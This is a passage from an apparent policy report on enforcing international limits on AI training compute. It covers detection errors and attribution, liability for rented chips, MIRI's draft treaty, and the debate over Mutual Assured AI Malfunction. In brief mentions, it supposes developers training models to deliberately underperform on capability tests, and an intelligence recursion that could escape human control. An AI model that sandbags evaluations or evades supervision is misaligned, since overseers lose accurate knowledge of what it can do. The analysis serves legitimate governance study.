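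When deterrence works, each alarm is more likely to be false. If the share of cheats in the example falls from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, only 3.5 per cent of the sites that fail a single test are guilty. Officials who have seen many false alarms may then dismiss a real one.

Lower compute thresholds lead to more false alarms because they bring in more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. If nearly all of these sites are compliant and the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, testing every site above 10 MW once would produce between 17 and 66 false alarms, while testing every site above 0.1 MW once would produce between 500 and 1,500.

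### Deterrence when the culprit is uncertain

Even a correct alarm may leave several suspects. In 1998 the US Defense Department detected intrusions into military networks and initially blamed Iraq, but the hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses this case to illustrate misidentification, which it distinguishes from false alarms and undetected attacks. Its model shows how each kind of error affects deterrence.

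In the model, several potential attackers face one defender, and at most one of them has an opportunity to attack at a time. The defender sees imperfect evidence and decides whom to punish, if anyone. It gets a benefit of y from punishing a guilty party and y − 1 from punishing an innocent one, on a scale that sets the difference to 1. It therefore punishes a suspect only if it believes the chance of guilt exceeds 1 − y. A defender with y = 0.25 must be more than 75 per cent sure. In the inspection example above, it would punish a site flagged by two tests, but not a site flagged by only one. An attacker weighs its gain against how much attacking raises its own risk of punishment.

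This makes the attackers' decisions depend on one another. If one of them attacks more often, the defender suspects it more and the others less. The others then run a smaller risk, so they attack more often too. Wolitzky told MIT News that if the United States instinctively retaliated against Russia and China after every cyberattack, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity. A government that blamed its main rival for every hidden cluster of chips would let everyone else hide chips with the same impunity.

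Better detection can weaken deterrence if investigators cannot tell who carried out the newly detected attacks. Baliga and colleagues give an example in which Iran wants to deter cyberattacks by Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who is responsible. At first it misses a third of each country's attacks. All the Israeli attacks it detects look Israeli, but so do half of the Saudi attacks it detects. The other half look Saudi. In equilibrium Israel takes 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50 per cent. An attack that looks Israeli therefore has a 76 per cent chance of being Israeli, which is just enough for Iran to retaliate.

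Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these look like Saudi attacks. An attack that looks Saudi is now more likely to be Israeli, so Iran stops retaliating for such attacks. Saudi Arabia no longer risks punishment and attacks at every opportunity. Some of those extra attacks look Israeli, which lowers Iran's confidence that an attack that looks Israeli really is Israeli from 76 to 62 per cent, and it stops retaliating for those as well. Israel then also attacks whenever it can, so Iran deters no attacks even though it detects more of them than before.

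Governments still have reason to improve detection. In the model, attacks fall when detection improves and investigators remain as good at identifying the culprit in the cases they detect. Attacks also fall when false alarms become rarer. The danger comes from discoveries that add suspects without adding evidence about which of them is guilty.

Waiting for certainty can also backfire. In another of the paper's examples, the United States sees suspicious traffic from North Korean servers in three quarters of attacks and in a quarter of cases without one. American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and they find it in a quarter of its attacks. Suspicious traffic without the code is now more likely to be a false alarm, so the United States retaliates less often when it sees only the traffic, and North Korea's attack rate rises from 25 to 33 per cent. Similarly,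 once some AI chips can produce records that prove a forbidden run, a regulator may hesitate to act on power data alone, even where that data used to be enough.

These results assume that violators know how good the defender's evidence is, and that the defender chooses its response only after seeing that evidence. A defender that commits in advance to a response for each kind of evidence can do better. In the model, such a commitment never makes any attacker more aggressive and usually makes all of them less so. The best commitment may still punish less after very ambiguous evidence. It reserves the toughest response for attackers who are easy to identify or who respond most to threats, who are not necessarily the most aggressive. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) also finds situations in which a defender that identifies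 attackers imperfectly can deter them by signalling its capacity to retaliate.

### Who answers for a run on rented chips

Renting out compute makes it harder to tell who committed a violation, because the company that owns the chips is often not the one using them. Suppose a regulator's power meters show that a cloud provider's data centre carried out a forbidden run. The customer may have lied about its work, or the provider may have known about the run or carried it out itself. If the regulator thinks only one of them is guilty and considers each equally likely, it can be only 50 per cent confident that either one did it. A regulator that requires 75 per cent confidence will therefore punish neither.

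Adding more power meters might repeat Iran's mistake, because the meters would reveal more runs without showing who ran them. The regulator also needs records that connect each computation to a customer and each customer to a real person or company. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require providers to check their customers' identity. Even good records at one provider may not be enough, since a customer can rent from several, each of which sees only part of the total, so someone has to add up the customer's use across all of them.

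A law can also decide in advance who is responsible. The American export rule of November 2026 partly does this by putting its licence requirement on suppliers. The supplier then has to know who the data centre's customers are, and the government does not have to prove what any customer computed. This makes sense because providers can check their customers more easily than a regulator can. But if a customer deceives a provider, the provider may be punished for something it could not have prevented, while the customer moves to another cloud.

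A better rule might hold the provider responsible unless it has kept proper records and hands them over, in which case responsibility would pass to the customer. This would let an honest provider protect itself without letting a dishonest one avoid punishment just by knowing nothing. The rule would still have to allow for both being guilty, because a provider and its customer may be working together, whereas Baliga and colleagues assume that attackers act separately.

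States face a similar question about whether a government answers for a company on its territory. Foreign investigators may be able to prove that a run took place in a private data centre without knowing whether the government ordered it, tolerated it or had no idea. Baker and colleagues allow the party that has to prove its compliance to be either a company or a government that controls the companies within its borders. Making the government answerable for every violation on its territory spares outsiders an investigation they are badly placed to carry out. However, a government that expects punishment for a violation it knew nothing about has a reason to cover it up when it finds out.

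An agreement could avoid this by judging governments on their response. When inspectors present credible evidence of a violation, the government would have to open the site, stop the run and hand over the records by a fixed deadline. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or that the agreement could make refusal itself a violation. Inspectors can see a refusal and know which government is responsible. This would help more with punishing violations than with interrupting them, because a three-day run would probably end before the deadline.

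## Punishments proposed against states

Governments that suspect another state of a forbidden training run can respond in many ways, from asking for an explanation to bombing a data centre. Some proposals write these responses into an agreement between states. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) needs no agreement, because it relies on rivals acting to protect themselves. The evidence for both approaches consists of draft rules, strategic argument and a few probabilities that one analyst estimated by judgement.

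### Responding to ambiguous evidence

Inspectors will probably find suspicious evidence more often than proof. Baker and colleagues propose a series of increasingly severe responses to such evidence. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, ideally through a permanent commission of experts, which scholars of arms control consider useful for clearing up misunderstandings. If the explanation is unconvincing, they could interview more of the site's staff or rerun a larger sample of its computations. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar when it recounts all the material at a nuclear facility. Such an investigation takes up even an innocent operator's time, so every operator has a reason to keep clear records.

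If doubts remain, inspectors could ask to see information that the verification system normally keeps secret. Software that usually reports only whether a site complies could release more detail, and people could start reading records that only software had checked, beginning with the operator's staff. Foreign inspectors would look at the code itself only as a last resort.

In an emergency, inspectors could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its data centres while they investigate. This would stop any violation on those chips but would be expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, a rental price that Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, leaving 100,000 chips idle for 30 days would waste about $144 million of computing time, not counting lost business. An agreement would therefore need some protection against rivals who raise false alarms to slow each other down.

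Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, to stop a state from building up a serious violation out of many doubtful ones. Suppose a state splits a forbidden project into ten small runs, each worth 3 units to it, and each run leaves inspectors 40 per cent sure of a violation. If they punish only when they are 75 per cent sure, the state gains 30 units and goes unpunished. If they instead impose 40 per cent of a 10-unit penalty for each run, the state loses 4 units for every 3 it gains, so splitting the project leaves it worse off. But if the inspectors' confidence is accurate, six out of ten of these penalties fall on innocent states, which then have less reason to sign the agreement or comply with it.

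### Penalties in a draft agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) contains a full enforcement procedure. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, it would bar states from training runs above 10^24 FLOP, from post-training (refining an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP, and from keeping clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities.

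The limit on clusters is very strict. At the rate assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, although they would reach the 10^22 monitoring threshold in 18 days. A state that secretly assembled 10,000 chips would break the agreement before it began training. Other states would then have grounds to act before the run, which might last only three days.

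Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP now would take about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years, just above the ban threshold. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training. It also lets its technical body lower the thresholds immediately, and the change can stand for up to 30 days without the governing council's approval. As a result, a training run that was lawful when it began could become a violation before it finished.

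A state that suspects another would first notify it. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the council then approves an inspection, the accused state has 24 hours to open the site, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. The process could take six days plus the council's deliberations. That should be fast enough to catch a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips, which takes about a month, but it would often be too slow for a run just above the limit.

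If the council finds a violation, it can impose closer monitoring, require the state to give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. But the council initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory or a finding against itself, so the formal penalties would work mainly against other states.

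Protective Actions avoid this veto because a state may take them without the council's prior approval. The state must have credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence or is about to start. The actions range from cyber operations to seizing chips and destroying data centres. Except in an emergency, the state must first try milder measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, and it may not use the operation to take territory or change a regime. The council reviews the action afterwards.

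These limits make Protective Actions more a way to interrupt a project and compel a state to abandon it than a punishment. A state that stops its project and surrenders the chips can expect the attacks to end, so it has good reason to give in once it is caught. But it has less reason not to try, because the worst it can expect is to lose the project, the chips and some trade. Scher and colleagues want harsher treatment of individuals. Their draft would require governments to punish people who conduct banned research severely enough to deter them, and it cites the fines and prison sentences in the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent.

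The draft also claims that Protective Actions are lawful self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. This is a considerable stretch, because the article refers to armed attack and training a model is not an armed attack. Members promise not to retaliate for justified actions, but a target outside the agreement and its allies have made no such promise.

### States that refuse to join

A country that never signed the agreement would not violate it by training a large model, but could still ruin it for the countries that signed. In a post about such countries, MIRI proposes rewards as well as penalties. Members would get access to the coalition's data centres for approved uses, and richer members would help poorer ones with the cost of monitoring. Countries that stayed outside would lose access to advanced chips and face import bans on their AI services. If they moved towards superintelligence,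 the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling their hardware.

Cutting off a country's access to chips is the most promising of these penalties because a few firms, such as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch machine-maker ASML, dominate the supply chain. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so an excluded country would slowly lose its existing computing capacity. MIRI thinks a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could make it virtually impossible for anyone else to produce the best chips.

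The same measure is much weaker against China. China is trying to reproduce every step of the supply chain, although MIRI describes its progress as slow. A coalition that has to punish China has also already lost one of its two essential members. A state leaving the agreement must give 12 months' notice and help dismantle its large clusters during that time. A state that intended to race for superintelligence would be unlikely to cooperate, and it would face Protective Actions whether or not it followed the withdrawal procedure.

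MIRI presents North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat countries that pursue dangerous technology. North Korea is a discouraging precedent because it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, suffered crippling sanctions and built nuclear weapons anyway. The sanctions may still have discouraged other countries from following it, but a single successful superintelligence project could defeat the purpose of the agreement.

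MIRI acknowledges that members who doubted they could stop an outsider might respond by breaking the limits themselves. Resuming development is also the only punishment in Gan's model of a pause, but it hurts the punisher too and removes the protection the agreement was meant to provide.

### Comparing the responses

The table compares the main responses. Its entries are rough judgements based on how each measure works.

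| Response | Speed | Cost to the target | Cost to the punisher | Reversible? | Punishes or interrupts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and closer inspection | Days | Low | Low | Yes | Neither |
| Switching off data centres | Hours, if the target cooperates | High | Low, unless it has to pause too | Yes, apart from lost time | Interrupts |
| Surrender of chips | Weeks, if the target cooperates | High | Low | Only if someone returns the chips | Both |
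| Sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans | Days to impose, months to hurt | Depends on its foreign trade | Lost trade | Mostly | Punishes |
| Ban on new chips | Months to years | Grows as its chips age | Lost sales | Yes, apart from lost growth | Punishes, and slows later runs |
| Resuming one's own development | Weeks to months | Loss of the other side's restraint | The same loss, plus the cost of racing | With difficulty | Punishes |
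| Covert sabotage or cyberattack | Fast, but only after long preparation | Delay and repairs | Risk of exposure and retaliation | Often | Interrupts |
| Strikes on data centres | Hours or days after a decision | Very high | Risk of war | No | Interrupts, and destroys the investment |

The quick and safe measures are switching off machines and handing over chips, which only the target state can do. Outsiders can impose sanctions without its consent, but these take months to have an effect, and a run may be over by then. If the target refuses to cooperate, only sabotage or force can stop a run already in progress.

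Sanctions are therefore better suited to deterring a run than to stopping one. To deter, they also need to outlast the violation, or a state could decide to violate and accept them temporarily. But a state that knows the sanctions will last has less reason to comply, so they work poorly for making it stop. A coalition could pursue both aims by setting a fixed penalty for the original violation and adding further measures that end as soon as the state complies.

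### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks and colleagues base MAIM on the fear that one state might gain sole control of superintelligence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, explains that such a state could invent new weapons much faster than its rivals and might find a way to neutralise their nuclear arsenals. Rivals could not rely on its promise to use this power peacefully, because nobody could enforce that promise afterwards.

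The argument also depends on a small lead becoming a large one. Hendrycks and Khoja believe this would happen through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development entirely on their own. A country that reached this point slightly ahead of the others might leave them far behind. It might also lose control of the systems it had built, since humans would supervise very little of the process. This second danger gives even the leader's allies a reason to object.

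Rivals must also be able to interfere. Hendrycks and Khoja consider AI projects easy targets. Data centres are large and give off too much heat to be easily built underground, most developers guard their secrets poorly, and a powerful state could block the supply of chips for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money that it needs to compete.

If all this is true, a government that seeks sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and should hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in roughly this situation, and recommend making it more stable with an agreed escalation ladder. The ladder starts with espionage, then moves up to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Moving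 up gradually gives the target several chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a milder measure is enough.

The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither side can prevent a nuclear attack, but each deters the other because enough of its weapons would survive to destroy the attacker. Under MAIM, rivals instead stop the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption, and say that it does not depend on retaliation or on anyone finding out who carried out the sabotage. A developer that expects a rival to wreck its project has a reason to hold back, even if it will never learn which rival did it.

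This makes timing much more important than in nuclear deterrence. A country that has suffered a nuclear attack can still retaliate hours later, but one that notices a superintelligence project too late may never be able to respond. MAIM therefore depends on interrupting projects, except at the top of the escalation ladder, where wider hostilities would also punish the state.

### Unclear red lines

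Rivals can interrupt a project in time only if they know what should prompt them to act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets out seven conditions for deterrence. It must be impossible to commit the unwanted act without crossing a red line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor that line and explain it. That state must also be able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the target stands to gain, and the target must weigh the two when deciding what to do. MIRI finds most of these conditions doubtful for MAIM and considers the red line its main weakness.

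Hendrycks and colleagues propose an intelligence recursion as a line that rivals should not allow anyone to cross. MIRI objects that this leaves almost no margin, because the dangerous step would be so close to ordinary use of AI in research. A developer could also automate its research gradually, so that no particular month looked like the moment to attack. Drawing the line earlier, at the capabilities that make a recursion possible, would not help much, because developers struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do, a better programming model is usually also a better AI researcher, and a finished model can improve considerably through further training.

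Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws work even though they use vague words such as "reasonable". If everything else fails, an early act of sabotage shows the target that it has gone too far.

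The reply is persuasive about vagueness but less so about gradual change. Everyone would know if the American power grid had gone down, even if they disagreed about whether the damage justified nuclear war, but rivals watching a developer automate its research might not agree that anything had happened. Vague laws also work partly because a court decides what they mean in each case, and no court would decide whether a recursion had begun. A state might use sabotage to show where its line is, but the target could interpret it as an attempt to gain an advantage, particularly if the saboteur was developing similar systems.

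MIRI recommends red lines much earlier in the process, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. The 16-chip limit in the draft agreement is one such line. It is far easier to define than a recursion, but states would have to stop many projects that are not dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states may need earlier lines if a recursion turns out to be too fast, and think inspections could help enforce them.

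### Seeing the project in time

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the advocates of MAIM admit. Sudden improvements could also surprise other states. Besides finding the data centres, rivals would need to know whether the AI inside them was doing its own research.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but attribute the danger to the race for superintelligence. They think states would be just as frightened without MAIM and would have fewer ways to reassure one another. They expect the threat of sabotage to persuade governments to accept inspections, which governments would otherwise be slow to introduce.

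MIRI calls this reasoning circular. A state that cannot tell whether its rival has crossed the red line cannot credibly threaten to attack in response, so it cannot use that threat to obtain the inspections that would let it tell. To avoid this, it would have to threaten targets it can already find, such as ordinary data centres or sites unrelated to AI. MIRI considers this unprecedented and notes that states have good reason to resist blackmail.

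Espionage could give a state enough information to demand an inspection, even if not enough to justify an attack. If the rival refused, the state would become more suspicious. But this approach works only if the rival remains fairly easy to spy on. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, lists weaker data-centre security as a possible policy for supporters of MAIM. Foreign governments could then see more and rely on cyberattacks instead of missiles, but they would also be able to steal the models, which could spread dangerous capabilities to more countries.

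### Whether sabotage would stop a project

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a determined state. Developers monitor training runs closely and save copies of the model along the way, so they would probably notice interference and could restart from an earlier version. They could switch off machines to contain an attack on the hardware, and attackers would find it hard to reach chips of different types at several companies. MIRI also reports that in war games the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both continued more slowly. A few games can't establish what real sabotage would achieve, because their results reflect what the players considered plausible.

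In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether even successful sabotage would deter. They argue that a state that gives up its programme under threat loses essentially the same thing as a state whose programme is sabotaged, so a threatened state might as well continue and hope the sabotage fails.

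The violator's calculation supports this, with the qualification that a state that stops early saves the money it has not yet spent. Suppose it would have to spend another 20 units to finish, and superintelligence would be worth 1,000. The threat of interruption alone deters it only if the chance of interruption is greater than 1,000/1,020, or about 98 per cent. If its rivals would also inflict 1,000 units of damage on other targets after stopping the project, a 50 per cent chance is enough. With a prize this large, most of the deterrence comes from the threat of wider hostilities. MIRI reaches the same conclusion without the numbers, and warns that threats of this kind are more likely to get out of control than a credible ability to stop the project.

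Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that continues its project regardless. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting the project, which would leave less for research. If rivals threatened the riskiest methods most severely, developers might choose safer ones. A state that ignored every warning and refused to negotiate would also reveal its intentions, and its rivals could then justify stronger action. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any government would continue if it expected these consequences.

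A reasonable defence of sabotage is that it does not have to stop a project for good if the aim is only to prevent one country from having superintelligence alone. But this defence relies on delay and higher costs rather than deterrence. Suppose one country is 12 months from superintelligence and its rival is 18. Three attacks that each delayed the leader by three months would put it at 21 months, so it could no longer expect to get there first. The former leader would then have the same reason to sabotage its rival, and the exchange could continue for as long as both had working data centres.

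Sabotage might also make a state distrust its own models. Delaney suggests that a rival could discourage a model's owner from using it for military purposes by secretly tampering with it, or merely by claiming to have done so. False claims would be easy to make, but a developer could eventually learn to ignore them.

### The nuclear comparison and the risk of war

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford is sceptical of the comparison with nuclear deterrence. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Delaney objected that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation and clear attribution that support MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these are the wrong standards for a policy of preemption. They add that MAD has lasted even though its assumptions, such as rational leaders and weapons that survive a first strike, have not always held.

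MAIM doesn't need weapons that could survive a first strike, but such weapons helped keep nuclear deterrence stable, because a country that knew it could retaliate had time to check whether a warning was genuine. Under MAIM, a country must destroy a rival's project before it succeeds, so it has a reason to act before it is sure. MAIM can deter without anyone proving who sabotaged a data centre, but the victim will still try to find out, and may blame the wrong country.

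Rehman and colleagues worry about premature attacks based on poor intelligence, and call threats to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja use the same words for a bid for total dominance, and regard sabotage as self-defence against it. They argue that the risk of escalation comes from superintelligence, not MAIM. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. An agreed escalation ladder would at least give it other options.

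Both sides can be partly right. If governments would attack threatening AI projects anyway, describing the steps in advance does not create the danger and may reduce it. But advocates of MAIM also want states to prepare for sabotage, to avoid protecting their projects in ways that look like drastic escalation, and to treat the pursuit of dominance through superintelligence as something close to an act of war. Those recommendations could make attacks more likely.

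### Which premises matter most

Delaney distinguishes between the prediction that states will behave as MAIM describes and the recommendation that they should. He assesses the prediction by imagining a scenario with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur, and estimating how likely each step is.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% |
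| If so, China's attacks delay American AI development by at least six months | About 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |
| All three | About 25% |

The combined figure depends heavily on the individual guesses. Raising each by ten percentage points would give 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten would give 15 per cent. The premises are also connected, as Delaney recognises, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate severely. The 25 per cent is best read as one informed person's view that the whole chain is possible but unlikely.

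The first premise depends on whether superintelligence could overcome nuclear weapons. Delaney doubts that it could do so completely, because states can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and a few dozen surviving warheads would be enough to deter. China may also not see the danger coming. Influential people there seem more sceptical than Americans that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney also point out that the two countries' AI capabilities are probably only months apart. If the gap stays that small, neither country may ever be able to dominate the other, and neither would need to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a few months' lead into a decisive one.

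China's willingness to attack depends on whether it fears American dominance more than American retaliation. Cyberattacks are already common between rivals, but missile strikes on American soil would break with decades in which nuclear powers have avoided major direct conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials understand what is at stake, and compare this to mutual assured destruction, which would have seemed absurd in 1930. China might also prefer to copy or steal American models, which would be much safer than an attack but less useful if China lacked the chips to run them.

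The last premise depends partly on China's behaviour. Delaney thinks the United States could slow down more easily if China did the same, and could explain the decision as a response to its own safety concerns. If China sabotaged American projects while continuing to race, the United States would probably escalate. The draft agreement and MAIM are therefore more similar than they first appear, because each needs restraint on both sides. Hendrycks and Khoja describe inspections and enforceable agreements as the more stable form of MAIM.

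Someone who accepts the prediction can still reject the recommendation. Delaney shows that the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe with and without extra time, and how much worse it would be for one country to dominate the future than for two to share it. A government that wants MAIM to succeed should build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and leave them somewhat exposed. If it prefers to race, it should instead protect its data centres and threaten severe retaliation.

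Some analysts want to protect AI projects to promote stability rather than to win a race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry resilient enough to withstand attacks, so that rivals have less reason to start a conflict. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) similarly recommends combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance instead of threatening preventive war. Mueller and Mazarr had earlier co-written the RAND commentary on MAIM with Rehman.

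Resilience to sabotage is a form of deterrence by denial, aimed at the saboteur instead of the developer. A country that expects sabotage to fail has less reason to try it, so resilience would reduce the danger of a hasty attack. But it would also protect a project that really was dangerous, and rivals who could no longer sabotage that project might have to choose between accepting it and using much greater force. Whether resilience makes war less likely therefore depends on whether states can reassure one another about what the protected data centres are doing.

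## Making threats and assurances believable

Most punishments for a forbidden training run also hurt the state that imposes them, through lost trade or the risk of war. A government may gladly threaten them beforehand, because the threat might prevent the run. But once the violator has finished the model and copied it, no punishment will take the model away, and the main remaining benefit of punishing is to discourage others. If that benefit is worth 2 units to the government and punishing does it 5 units of harm, it does better not to punish, and a violator who can work this out will ignore the threat.

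A threat to interrupt a training run is easier to believe than a threat to punish it afterward, because stopping an unfinished run still prevents harm. To make a threat of punishment believable, a government has to show it will act even when acting no longer seems worthwhile. Political scientists have studied this problem for decades in disputes over territory and weapons. Their models, experiments and case studies apply to compute only by analogy, since no government has yet tried to punish another for a training run.

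### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) compares two costly signals, meaning acts that others believe because a bluffer would be unwilling to do them. In one, a leader ties their own hands by making a threat in public, so that backing down brings an audience cost, such as lost votes or a damaged reputation. Suppose a president promises on television to ban trade with any country that hosts an unauthorised run. Imposing the ban would leave the government 3 units worse off (a gain of 2 minus a loss of 5), so it will keep the promise only if the audience cost of breaking it is more than 3.

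A leader can also sink costs by spending resources in advance that can't be recovered. This doesn't make punishment more attractive later, but it can show whether the government making the threat is resolved or bluffing. Suppose a signal costs 5, and successful deterrence is worth 10 to a resolved government and 4 to a bluffer. The resolved government gains 5 by sending the signal, while the bluffer would lose 1 and so doesn't send it. If the signal cost only 3, the bluffer would send it too, so it wouldn't distinguish between them.

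In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, so a leader who sends one always responds if challenged. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but this creates a greater risk of war, because a leader who has made retreat more damaging will find it hard to back down if the other side goes ahead anyway. Fearon found it puzzling that the model's logic against bluffing does not seem to hold in every real crisis.

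### Instalment and reducible costs

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) added two more signals by asking when a government bears a signal's cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost.

| Signal | When the government pays | Does the cost depend on what it does later? | Compute example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it backs down | A public promise to ban trade with violators |
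| Sunk costs | Now | No | Giving up chip sales to a suspect country before there is proof |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | A ten-year commitment to pay for inspectors |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers some of the cost by carrying out the threat | New suppliers for minerals it now buys from the suspect country |

Instalment costs are less certain than sunk costs because a later government may stop paying. A ten-year inspection budget may therefore also need a hand-tying commitment, such as a contract with heavy cancellation fees.

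Reducible costs change the later decision directly. If the government in the first example spends 4 units now on alternative suppliers, a trade ban might cost it only 1 more unit instead of 5. Punishing still brings a benefit of 2, so the government would then choose to punish even without an audience to hold it to its word. Quek's own examples include bomb shelters, which cost money immediately but make a later war less painful.

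Quek tested the four signals on 1,707 American adults recruited online. Each read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory and learned that its signal carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out the threat.

| Signal | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
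| Instalment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Among small costs, only reducible ones made the threat more believable. Small costs of other kinds did no better than a free threat, perhaps because they suggested that the country was unwilling to bear larger ones. The evidence that instalment costs helped was weak even when they were large.

The table is a poor guide to which signal is best overall. All four signals are equivalent when the cost is zero, yet their ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording of the questions evidently mattered about as much as many of the effects, so comparing results within each row is safer. An earlier experiment by Quek was less encouraging about sunk costs. Resolved players were more likely to pay them, but their opponents were no more likely to give way.

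### Do leaders tie their hands?

Survey experiments suggest that audience costs exist. In one by Michael Tomz (2007), Americans thought worse of a president who threatened force and then backed down than of one who had stayed out from the start. But survey respondents are told directly about the broken threat, while a real leader can blur or reinterpret it. Quek cites Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found hardly any in which audience costs mattered much.

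Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues mainly from Cold War history that leaders fear a binding promise will drag them into the wrong war, so they usually keep a way out. According to Reiter, every alliance treaty since 1945 contains wording that lets members avoid fighting without breaking the treaty. Leaders who want to seem more credible are more likely to sink costs, which leaves their later choices open.

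This fear is especially reasonable for compute, where most alarms may be false. After a false alarm, a government that had promised automatic punishment would have to punish an innocent operator or incur the audience cost. Under the American export rule, the government commits only to considering consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, which avoids this dilemma but weakens the threat.

Reiter's argument is about commitments to go to war. He accepts that governments may choose differently in other areas, such as criminal sentencing. Fixed penalties for smugglers are therefore more realistic than a fixed promise to attack a data centre.

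### Red lines and small breaches

A threat also has to make clear which act will bring punishment. A limit of 10^24 FLOP does this well because a developer can calculate the size of a planned run in advance, and an inspector with the same records should get nearly the same answer. The parties still have to settle some details, such as whether failed attempts count towards the total.

A capability threshold, such as a ban on models that can automate AI research, is closer to what governments fear but much harder to apply. Because developers struggle to predict a model's abilities, as MIRI pointed out, a breach may be discovered only when it is too late to interrupt the run. Test results also depend on which tasks the testers choose and how skilfully they prompt the model, and a developer could deliberately train the model to do badly. Even an honest result can be disputed. If the limit is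 a 50 per cent success rate and a model solves 55 out of 100 problems, its true rate could plausibly be between 45 and 65 per cent.

A violator can exploit this vagueness by advancing in steps too small to justify a response, which strategists call salami tactics. Suppose a state commits ten breaches that each harm its rival by 1 unit, and punishing the state would harm the rival by 5. The rival has no reason to punish any single breach, but it loses 10 units in total. It would have done better to punish the first breach if that had stopped the rest.

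A numerical limit makes salami tactics harder but doesn't rule them out. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP, few governments would start a trade war over a run of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is hardly more dangerous than a legal one. A developer could also train a model in ten stages of 2 × 10^23 FLOP, each well below the limit. But operations, unlike small gains in capability, can easily be added up, so a rule can count all the compute that went into a model. Under such a rule, the sixth stage would break the limit.

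Small breaches are also easier to deter with small penalties, like the partial penalties Baker and colleagues propose for doubtful evidence. A government that would never accept a loss of 5 units to punish a minor breach may well accept a loss of half a unit.

The two kinds of threshold can also work together. Crossing a compute threshold could lead to an inspection, and the severe penalties could apply only to a developer that refuses the inspection or is found to have built something dangerous. The EU's AI Act already treats its compute threshold similarly, as a presumption of risk that the developer can dispute.

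### Reputation for resolve

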